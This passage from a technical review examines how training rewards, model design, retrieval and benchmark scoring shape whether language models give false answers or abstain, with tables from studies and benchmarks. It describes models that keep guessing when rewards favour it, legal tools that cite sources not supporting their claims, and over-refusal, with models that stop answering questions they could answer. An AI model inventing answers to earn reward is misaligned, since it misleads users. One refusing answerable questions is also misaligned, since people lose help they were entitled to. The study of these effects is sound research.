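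Preference training aimed at abstention gives inconsistent results. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and should refuse when the image doesn't contain the answer. In one test condition, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, a variant of DPO, produced refusal rates of 84% to 95%. DPO produced 89% with one model but only 40% and 31% with two others. Even where refusal rates were high, up to a third of some models' responses were mixed rather than clean abstentions.

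A drop in abstention after preference tuning isn't necessarily harmful, either. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference optimization to reduce the excessive refusals that often remain when a model is taught to refuse through supervised examples alone. The tuned model should abstain less often on questions it can answer and just as often on the rest. An overall abstention rate can't show whether a drop came from questions the model can answer or from ones it can't.

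None of these studies isolates how ordinary preference labels affect abstention learned from matched examples, and no other experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. A suitable experiment would start with a model like the one Gekhman and colleagues trained on relabelled examples. One copy would get ordinary preference training, and another would get the same training plus pairs that rank "I don't know" above a false answer. Asking the original model and both copies the same known and unknown questions would show how much abstention the ordinary labels remove and whether the added pairs preserve it.

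## Larger models, reasoning models and other architectures

Instead of matching the fine-tuning examples to the information a model already has, a developer could build a larger network, choose a different design, or train the model to reason in writing before it answers. These changes can eliminate false answers that arise because a model can't use information it has learned. They can't supply a fact missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday, and a stronger model isn't necessarily more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks that fact.

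### Errors that a better design removes

The theorem about base models relates false statements to mistakes on a quiz, in which the model's probabilities serve to sort statements into valid and invalid. Kalai and colleagues extend it to whole designs. Let G contain every sorting rule that one could get from a design by choosing any weights for the network and any probability as the cutoff, and let opt(G) be the share of the quiz that the best of these rules gets wrong. A trained model can't beat the best rule its design allows, so err_iiv is at least opt(G), and the earlier bound becomes

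err ≥ 2·opt(G) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last two terms are unchanged, and δ again measures miscalibration. Collecting more text doesn't lower opt(G), so if opt(G) is large, a calibrated model of that design will keep making errors however good its corpus is.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and then the same sentence starting with "He". In both cases the model's only input is "out of". If it gives "her mind" a probability of q, its error probability is 1 − q for the first sentence and q for the second, which averages to one half whatever q is. They get the same figure from a version of the bound for questions with C options and one right answer, err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G), where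 C is 2 and opt(G) is 1/2.

To fix this, the window would have to extend back eight words to include the pronoun. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10³² possible eight-word contexts, far too many for any corpus to cover. Modern networks don't need to have seen each context before, so they complete both sentences easily. A better architecture can therefore reduce false answers without any change to the reward.

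Letter counting is a less clear case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give just the number if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. Language models process text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its chain of thought (the text it writes before answering) and correctly counted one D.

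Kalai and colleagues class this as a poor-model error, assuming that the two models had similar training data. But R1 uses V3's architecture with further-trained weights, so that architecture could count letters all along. V3 was a poor fit within a good enough model family, and opt(G) doesn't measure that kind of failure. R1 also succeeded by finding the right answer, which isn't evidence that it would be more likely to abstain on a question where spelling things out wouldn't help.

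### A database that never guesses

Kalai and colleagues point out that a network is less reliable for references to published work than a plain database of titles compiled from the same training text.

Their system that never hallucinates, the question database with a calculator, works on the same principle. It answers questions stored in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and it abstains on everything else.

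It works because a lookup that finds no entry reliably indicates that the system doesn't have the answer. A language model has no such built-in signal, since it produces probabilities for the next word whether or not it has learned the fact. The familiarity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku play a similar role, but the model had to learn them during training, and they misfire on well-known names.

But the database lacks nearly everything that makes a language model useful. It can't recognise a question in new words unless somebody has stored that wording too, and it can't summarise a document or combine two facts into a third. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that formalises this trade-off by showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or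 fail to produce the full range of valid output.

The database also doesn't change the incentive. If labellers slightly prefer a false answer to an abstention, a model that knows the same facts and invents the rest will earn a higher reward than the database. A developer who relied on the labels would choose the model that invents answers. So architecture can guarantee abstention, but only if the developer accepts a lower reward.

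### Must every model err somewhere?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes a stronger-sounding argument, based on the theory of computation, that no architecture could be free of hallucination. Its first proof lists all the models in some computable family as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers. Every model in the family is therefore wrong about at least one question, whatever its design or training.

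The proof is limited because it constructs the truth from the models' answers. It shows that for every list of models there is some set of truths about which they all hallucinate, but not that any particular model must hallucinate about actual chemical symbols or birthdays. It also treats "I don't know" as an incorrect answer, so a model that always abstained would count as hallucinating.

A second theorem states that every model errs on infinitely many questions. The printed proof doesn't quite establish this, because it assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model gets only one question. Cycling through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would repair the proof, but the theorem would still have the same two limitations as the first.

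The paper's argument from the halting problem does concern real truths. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a language model were wrong in only finitely many cases, one could correct those with a table of the right answers and so decide every case. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases. However, the theorem allows only two outputs, "stops" and "doesn't stop". A system that can also answer "I don't know" can run the program for a million steps, answer "stops" if it has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, and never be wrong.

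These results show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they leave open the possibility of a model that abstains whenever it would be wrong. They are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that rewarding guesses keeps models from abstaining.

The paper also gives a counting argument that a model of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. Larger models can store more, but storage is less of a constraint than it sounds. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people, without their names, would take about 8.5 gigabytes, roughly half the size of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. The greater problem is that most of those birthdays never appear in the training text.

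### The same model, told to guess

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini have similar knowledge but abstain at very different rates. If greater ability made models more honest about their ignorance, their rates should be similar. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, first with the original questions and then with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

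| Model | Told to guess? | Right | False | Abstained | False answers, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini scores almost 5 points higher than GPT-5-mini, which makes it look more knowledgeable. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini scores 1.6 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. GPT-5-mini scored lower on the plain questions mainly because it abstained more, rather than because it knew less.

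The change in GPT-5-mini's behaviour is more informative than the comparison between the models. Among the questions it didn't get right, it gave a false answer to a quarter without one added instruction and to nearly all with it. Its data, network and training reward were the same in both conditions. The instruction produced about 6 more right answers and 56 more false ones per hundred questions, so perhaps one in eleven of the answers it had been withholding was correct. Withholding such answers makes sense whenever the correctness threshold t is above about 0.09.

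This experiment can't show why GPT-5-mini was more cautious than o4-mini. OpenAI may have changed the labels, the fine-tuning examples, the network or all three. But the experiment is strong evidence that how often a model guesses can vary greatly while its knowledge stays almost the same.

### More reasoning, more false statements

Reasoning training made hallucination worse in a comparison by Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They put twelve models into six pairs, each with an ordinary model and a counterpart that reasons at length:

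- DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1
- Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B
- Qwen2.5-Instruct in three smaller sizes (14B, 7B and 1.5B) with versions trained on R1's reasoning
- Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with another version trained on R1's reasoning

They report far more hallucination in the reasoning models on three benchmarks. In TruthfulQA and HalluQA, the model writes an answer and another language model judges it. In HaluEval, the model must pick the correct one of two given answers, so it cannot abstain and has little chance to invent anything.

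To look for a cause, they read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from a wrong step in its reasoning. They attribute these errors to a reward that depends only on the final answer, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and so doesn't penalize false statements in the reasoning.

Their mathematical account has three parts. First, when right answers are rare, training gets a usable signal only occasionally, and that signal is large and erratic. If the chance of a right answer is p, the spread of the training signal relative to its average size is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. Second, training must keep the model's answers varied enough to find the right one by chance, which makes false answers more likely. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets a reward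 of 0, so it never receives a signal that would move it towards a better one.

The last point applies equally to a model that always abstains, since it would also earn 0 every time. The point therefore can't explain why training should favour a false answer over an admission of ignorance. A simpler explanation is that rewarding only correct final answers sets the threshold t to zero, just as an accuracy benchmark does. As this predicts, the Tülu 3 models abstained less after a stage of training on verifiably correct answers. But this can't explain the HaluEval results, where abstaining wasn't an option. Those look more like a loss of accuracy through faulty reasoning.

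The comparison also doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. Four of the six reasoning models learned by imitating text written by R1, and three of these were quite small. Schulman had warned about training a small model to copy the answers of a larger one that knows more. Some of the extra hallucination in these pairs may come from the example answers rather than from any reward.

Li and Ng change the reward and keep the network the same. Another language model checks each sentence of the reasoning against a source text and gives it 1 point if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The average over all sentences is added to the score for the final answer. Suppose a right answer usually comes with half of its sentences supported and none contradicted, and a wrong one with half contradicted and none supported. Their rewards are then 1.5 and −0.5. If an abstention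 contains nothing to check, it earns 0, and t rises from zero to 0.25. They report that models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained this way hallucinated less and got better at mathematics. The checker needs a source text for each question, so the method adds information to training as well as changing the incentive.

### Accuracy and guessing in current models

The most useful figures for newer models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures guessing directly. The testing company Artificial Analysis built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. It uses the net score, right answers minus wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. When it launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero.

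The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions). This is close to the measure needed to test the claim about incentives, which is how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one. However, the published rate counts a lucky guess as knowledge and a right answer that the model withheld as ignorance.

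If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate h, it answers a share h(1 − a) of all questions incorrectly, and its net score is a − h(1 − a). Any two of a, h and the net score therefore determine the third. The table uses this relation for the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which appeared in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated, in some cases from a model's absence from a published top three.

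| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66% | at most about 53% | at most about 18% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most about 48% | 4% | about 2–4% | at most 46 |

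Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a false answer about two times in three, six times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 is better if errors carry no penalty, but Carbon is better once the penalty exceeds roughly half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.35.

The same pattern has held since the benchmark began. In the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate models, while three Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In a later edition, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. No model ranked in the top three for both accuracy and low hallucination rate in these two editions, the current one or two others from 2026.

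The lack of overlap between the two top threes is only weak evidence of a trade-off. If the 86 models tested when v1.1 launched were ranked at random on both measures, the top threes would have no model in common about nine times out of ten. The rankings are evidence against the idea that the models with the most knowledge also guess least. They don't show that having more knowledge makes a model guess more, although guessing does raise accuracy slightly, which helps a model into the top three for accuracy while keeping it out of the other.

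Larger models don't always hallucinate less, either. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, larger models with public weights tended to be more accurate, but Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. In an edition from after GPT-6 Astra's release, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, though this may only be because it abstains on nearly every question.

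Individual figures may also be unreliable. In one edition, Artificial Analysis gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, down from 48% at launch. The drop looks more like a problem with the test run than a real improvement.

Accuracy and honesty can improve together. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If, for example, accuracy rose from 56% to 60%, false answers would have fallen from about 40% of all questions to about 20%. Had the model kept guessing as readily as before, the extra knowledge alone would have reduced them only to about 37%, so nearly all of the improvement would have come from abstaining more.

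Benchmark scoring may have contributed to this. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, so developers who want a high position now have a reason to penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had called for this kind of change to the main leaderboards. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but OpenAI had many other reasons to want a model that makes fewer things up.

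### Separating the network from the reward

These comparisons between released models cannot isolate the effect of architecture. GPT-6 Astra may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in its corpus, network, example answers and rewards, and a change in any of them could have lowered its hallucination rate. The same is true of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which come from different companies. The results are equally compatible with the claim that only the reward matters and with the claim that Google has found a network design that is better at detecting when it lacks the information to answer.

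To tell these apart, a developer could pretrain two networks of different design on the same corpus and fine-tune both on the same preference labels, with the same penalty β for drifting from the starting model. The developer would need to compare how often each network guesses before and after preference training. By the amplification formula, a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.1 multiply the odds of guessing by about 2.7 in any network. If one network guesses on 10% of unknown questions before preference training and the other on 30%, they should end up at about 23% and 54%. The final difference alone would look like an effect of architecture on the incentive, even though preference training had multiplied the odds of guessing by the same factor in both networks.

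The developer should therefore compare the change in the odds. If the odds grow by the same factor in both networks, architecture has affected only the starting point. If they grow by different factors, there are at least two possible reasons. One network may be better at detecting which questions it can't answer, so that training acts on the right cases. Or one may write more convincing guesses, which the same reward model scores higher. In that case, the more capable design would have the stronger incentive to hallucinate.

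## Retrieval from documents

Retrieval grounding, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model documents found for the question and asks it to answer from them. These documents may contain facts missing from the model's training text, such as a person's birthday, which a larger network couldn't supply. Retrieval improves many answers, but it changes the incentive to guess only if the person or program scoring the answers also uses the documents.

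### Two uses for a document

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with a question about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a US Supreme Court case. The system searches a legal database, either by matching keywords or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. It selects the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. The model then answers based on that prompt, and a legal tool normally cites its sources so the user can check them.

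Documents raise p, the model's chance of being right. They can also help a labeller or automatic checker notice false answers. That lowers W, the average reward for a wrong answer, which raises the correctness threshold t.

Retrieved documents can help a model answer, and they can help a checker grade its answers more strictly during training. Either can happen without the other. If a developer adds retrieval to a finished model, its weights don't change, so any habit of guessing that its earlier reward produced remains. If only the checker sees the documents during training, the model must still answer from memory, but under a stricter reward.

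Suppose that documents increase the share of wrong answers that raters catch from 30% to 70%. With the scores used earlier for imperfect raters (1 for an answer they believe, −1 for an error they catch and 0.3 for an abstention), t rises from −0.17 to 0.5. But this only happens if raters read the documents. A wrong answer with a link to a real source may look more trustworthy than one without, and if raters don't open the link, they will catch fewer errors than before.

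### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on jurisdiction or date, 30 that asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise.

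An answer counted as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Incomplete answers were refusals or correct statements without a citation. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
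| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, which answered the same questions without retrieval, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. (Earlier research had found rates of 58% to 82% for general-purpose models on other legal questions.) But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did respond, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Some of the apparent benefit of retrieval therefore came from answering fewer questions.

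The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4, because its prompt included the instruction "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary". This discourages abstaining, so part of the difference may come from the prompt rather than the missing documents. The tools also differ from GPT-4 in ways their makers don't disclose, although Westlaw's appears to use GPT-4.

Better search would have fixed only some of the errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, but to only 20% of those by Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents were relevant. In one case, the tool cited a Supreme Court decision as support for the opposite of what the court had held. In another, it stated that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court ruling, which a Nebraska court has no power to do.

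One of the examples is close to a pure test of guessing. When someone asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The search had found something similar to the question, and the model used it instead of abstaining. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because to notice them a user has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the answer. A labeller would have to do the same, so retrieval might even strengthen the incentive to hallucinate if labellers reward answers for having citations.

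These figures are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study does not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

Testing whether models still guess when given retrieved documents requires separating the questions the documents answer from those they don't. Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2024) did this in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, even if that answer is wrong. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it while in use. When Gemini 1.5 Pro classified contexts this way, it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases.

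Adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. A model with the right document should answer, so less abstention is not a fault in itself. The results are more informative for the 52 of the 115 human-labelled questions where the context was insufficient.

| Model, with insufficient context | Right | False | Abstained | False answers, share of questions not answered correctly |
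|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 37% | 54% | 40% |
| Gemma 27B | 10% | 35% | 56% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 73% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 15% | 62% | 20% |

All five models abstained on at least half of these questions, but they gave false answers to 15% to 40% of them. When GPT-4o answered, it was right about 60% of the time, which makes answering reasonable even under a fairly strict scoring rule. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered, it was right only about 21% of the time, so its answers were worthwhile on average only if t was below 0.21. Each of the 52 questions accounts for about 2 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

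The models are old, but newer research has found the same conflict. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The loss was greatest when a question left out information needed to answer it, because the models kept looking for evidence that couldn't exist. More reasoning also improved answers and reduced correct abstentions.

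These experiments show that retrieval doesn't remove the habit of guessing, but they can't show where the habit came from. Joren and colleagues suggest that any additional text may make a model more confident. If so, irrelevant documents could make a model overestimate its chance of being right and guess more, even if its training had rewarded abstaining.

### Withholding answers without retraining

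Making the system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would prevent some wrong answers but also discard many right ones. On some benchmarks, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes because the model had already learned the missing fact and sometimes because the question had only two possible answers.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. A simple statistical model predicted hallucinations from these two signals, and the system withheld an answer when the predicted risk exceeded a cutoff. The developer can choose this cutoff and might set a strict one for medical questions.

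Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised the share of given answers that were right by 2 to 10 percentage points, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining several facts, the gain was over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of questions. That is three or four fewer false answers per hundred questions, for the same number answered. For Gemma 27B on the Musique dataset, the label brought no improvement.

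The method applies the threshold after training, much as Gans recommends for predictors in general. The language model may still have an incentive to guess, but a separate program filters its guesses before they reach the user.

Fine-tuning models to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved documents. For 400 of the questions with insufficient context, they changed the answer to "I don't know". On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned model abstained on only 2% of questions, down from 9% before fine-tuning, and its false answers rose from 44% to 57%.

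This result is weak evidence against training on answers that match the available information, although it seems to contradict the relabelling experiments of Gekhman and colleagues. Unlike in their training set, many of the answers here probably still went beyond what the documents supported. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA questions came with sufficient context. If the sample was typical, about 1,120 of the 2,000 had insufficient context, and after relabelling, roughly 720 of those still taught the model to give a specific answer. Joren and colleagues also picked the version of each model with the most right answers, which favours versions that guess.

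### Documents as the basis for a reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave the documents to the checker instead. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model that had already been fine-tuned. For each training prompt, they searched the web using a reference answer and stored up to ten pages. The model wrote its answer without seeing these pages. A program then selected the passages most relevant to that answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, looked for contradictions between the passages and the answer. The reward was 0 if it found any and 1 if it found none.

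An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. If the checker catches a share d of wrong answers, then C and A are both 1, W is 1 − d, and

t = (1 − (1 − d))/(1 − (1 − d)) = 1.

As long as the checker catches some errors, the threshold is 1, no matter how many it misses. Answering can therefore never earn more than abstaining, even when the model is almost certain. In the earlier case of human raters, missed errors lowered the threshold.

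A model that only maximised this reward could abstain on everything. The β penalty prevents this by preserving correct answers that the model already tended to give. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model produced very short, uninformative answers.

They also trained the same model with other methods. One used DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had a larger share of supported claims. Another used reinforcement learning with an overall quality score from a language model, which is closer to ordinary preference training. A third rewarded the share of claims that the documents supported, a measure called VeriScore. The last column of the table comes from AlpacaEval, which uses a language model's preferences in place of human ones.

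| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | False answers to short questions | PopQA accuracy when told to guess | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 61% | 20.2% | 54.7 |
| DPO, more factual answer preferred | 53% | 57% | 18.6% | 53.0 |
| Quality score | 65% | 58% | 19.2% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 41% | 42% | 19.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction with documents | 38% | 28% | 20.6% | 53.9 |

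The three reinforcement-learning runs come close to the reward half of the two-by-two test proposed at the start. They use the same network, and its accuracy when told to guess on PopQA (a set of short factual questions) indicates that its knowledge hardly changes. The rate of false answers to short questions falls by more than half with the contradiction reward but barely changes with the quality score. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so training on that score gives a model little incentive to avoid such errors.

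On PopQA, the contradiction reward made the model abstain on 55% of questions, up from about 8%. The model gave only about 2 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, so perhaps one in twenty of the additional answers it withheld would have been correct.

The small improvement from DPO doesn't show that labels favouring abstention would fail. The training pairs compared more factual answers with less factual ones, not guesses with abstentions, and Chen and colleagues point out that even the preferred answers contained errors.

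### What happens to the detail

A model can also avoid false statements by writing less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method from Peking University and Xiaomi that checks each claim separately. In some training tasks, the model was given a long reference text. In others, only the checker had the documents, and the model had to rely on memory.

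The checker, another language model, labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of support (a greeting, for example). Its instructions are to be extremely strict and to choose "unsupported" unless it can quote clear evidence. An answer earns 1 point only if every claim passes. It then loses up to 0.2 points for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for giving too little information.

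Suppose that a bare answer is certain to pass but loses the full 0.2 for lack of detail, so it scores 0.8. A detailed answer avoids that penalty but might contain an error. It scores higher on average only if the chance that every claim passes is above 80%. If the detailed answer has ten extra claims and their errors are independent, each must have about a 98% chance of passing. A model that is 95% sure of each extra claim would score higher on average by leaving out all ten.

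The results fit this calculation. Wang and colleagues report the average number of claims and the share that were correct, and the figures below for their models are the product of the two. The last row comes from Chen and colleagues' contradiction reward.

| Model and task | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, long factual answers | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
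| Qwen3-4B, answers from a supplied text | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, long factual answers | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B, answers from a supplied text | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |

For biographies, where the models had invented most of their claims, the method removed many false statements with little or no loss of true ones. The loss was much greater when the model had a text to work from: MiMo-7B lost about seven true claims to avoid fewer than two false ones. That might still be worthwhile if the lost claims were padding, but the counts don't measure how useful they were.

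Wang and colleagues removed the β penalty, which may have made this worse because nothing then kept the model close to its earlier, more detailed answers. When they rewarded the number of claims instead, the answers became longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three versions they compared. Another version rewarded answers that a language model rated as more informative than the original model's, but this didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims.

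On biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no false claims rose from 5% to 44% after training. But a refusal counts as correct because it contains no claims, and human evaluators found that the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of these questions. Refusals may account for about two thirds of the 44%.

The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave half of the training prompts an instruction to admit ignorance. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. In the short-question tests, Chen and colleagues also told their model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, so it isn't clear how often it would abstain in an ordinary conversation.

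### Questions that no document can settle

A private person's birthday may not appear in any document. A legal question may be too new for any court to have answered it, or it may depend on details the user left out. In these cases, the reward depends on how the checker treats a claim it can neither confirm nor refute.

Under the contradiction reward, an invented birthday scores 1 because no page contradicts it, and an abstention also scores 1. The reward no longer favours guessing, but it doesn't directly train a model that already invents such dates to stop. The model might still stop if the caution it learned on other questions carried over. Chen and colleagues didn't train on questions of this kind, because they discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three documents.

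Under the stricter rule of Wang and colleagues, the invented birthday gets no credit for accuracy because the documents don't support it, while an abstention passes the check. This removes the incentive to invent the birthday, but the rule also denies credit to true statements that are missing from the documents. A model trained this way could learn to leave out correct but poorly documented facts.

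In *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) checked a model's statements against Wikipedia. They labelled statements that Wikipedia couldn't settle as "vague" and used separate labels for right and wrong statements that the model had hedged. False and unverifiable statements lost reward in principle, while a second score rewarded useful information so that the model wouldn't simply refuse or write very short answers. With these labels, a developer can set different penalties for an unsupported claim and a proven error, which an all-or-nothing reward doesn't allow.

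The documents can also be wrong or out of date. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as valid law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A checker given only the older case would have found support for the rule and rewarded the answer.

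## Rewards for calibrated confidence and abstention

When a training question has a known answer, a program can check the model's response against it, and the developer can directly set the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most reasoning training gives wrong answers and abstentions the same reward, so the correctness threshold t is zero. A developer can raise t by rewarding abstentions more than wrong answers, or can have the model state its confidence and score that too.

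### Scoring abstentions above errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets t to 0.5. They compared this with a right-or-wrong reward that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents.

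Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question, then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group contains five wrong answers and three abstentions. Under the right-or-wrong reward, all eight score −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, abstentions score 0 and the average is −0.625, so abstaining becomes more likely. If three of the wrong answers had been right, the average would be above zero and abstaining would become less likely.

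The table shows Llama's results, averaged over the four question sets. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Documents | Training reward | Right | False | Abstained | False answers, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| No | Right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| No | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
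| Yes | No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 87% |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Yes | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 34% |

The four rows with further training amount to the two-by-two test proposed at the start, with retrieved documents in place of better data. Under the right-or-wrong reward, documents reduce false answers from 63% to 48% of all questions, but the model still gives a false answer to almost every question it doesn't get right. Under the three-way reward, it gives a false answer to about a third of the questions it doesn't get right, with or without documents. For Qwen, that share is 99% without documents and 96% with them under the right-or-wrong reward, and 16% and 23% under the three-way reward.

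The claim about incentives predicts this pattern. But the rewards came from checking answers, so the experiment doesn't show that preference labels create the same incentive. Wei and colleagues also trained a baseline with RLHF, which gave false answers to between 45% and 63% of questions, depending on the model and setting.

The three-way reward led to 6 to 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the right-or-wrong reward. Between 12% and 22% of the withheld answers would have been right, far below the 50% threshold, so withholding them was worthwhile on average.

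Changing the reward for abstaining also moved behaviour in the expected direction. These results are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
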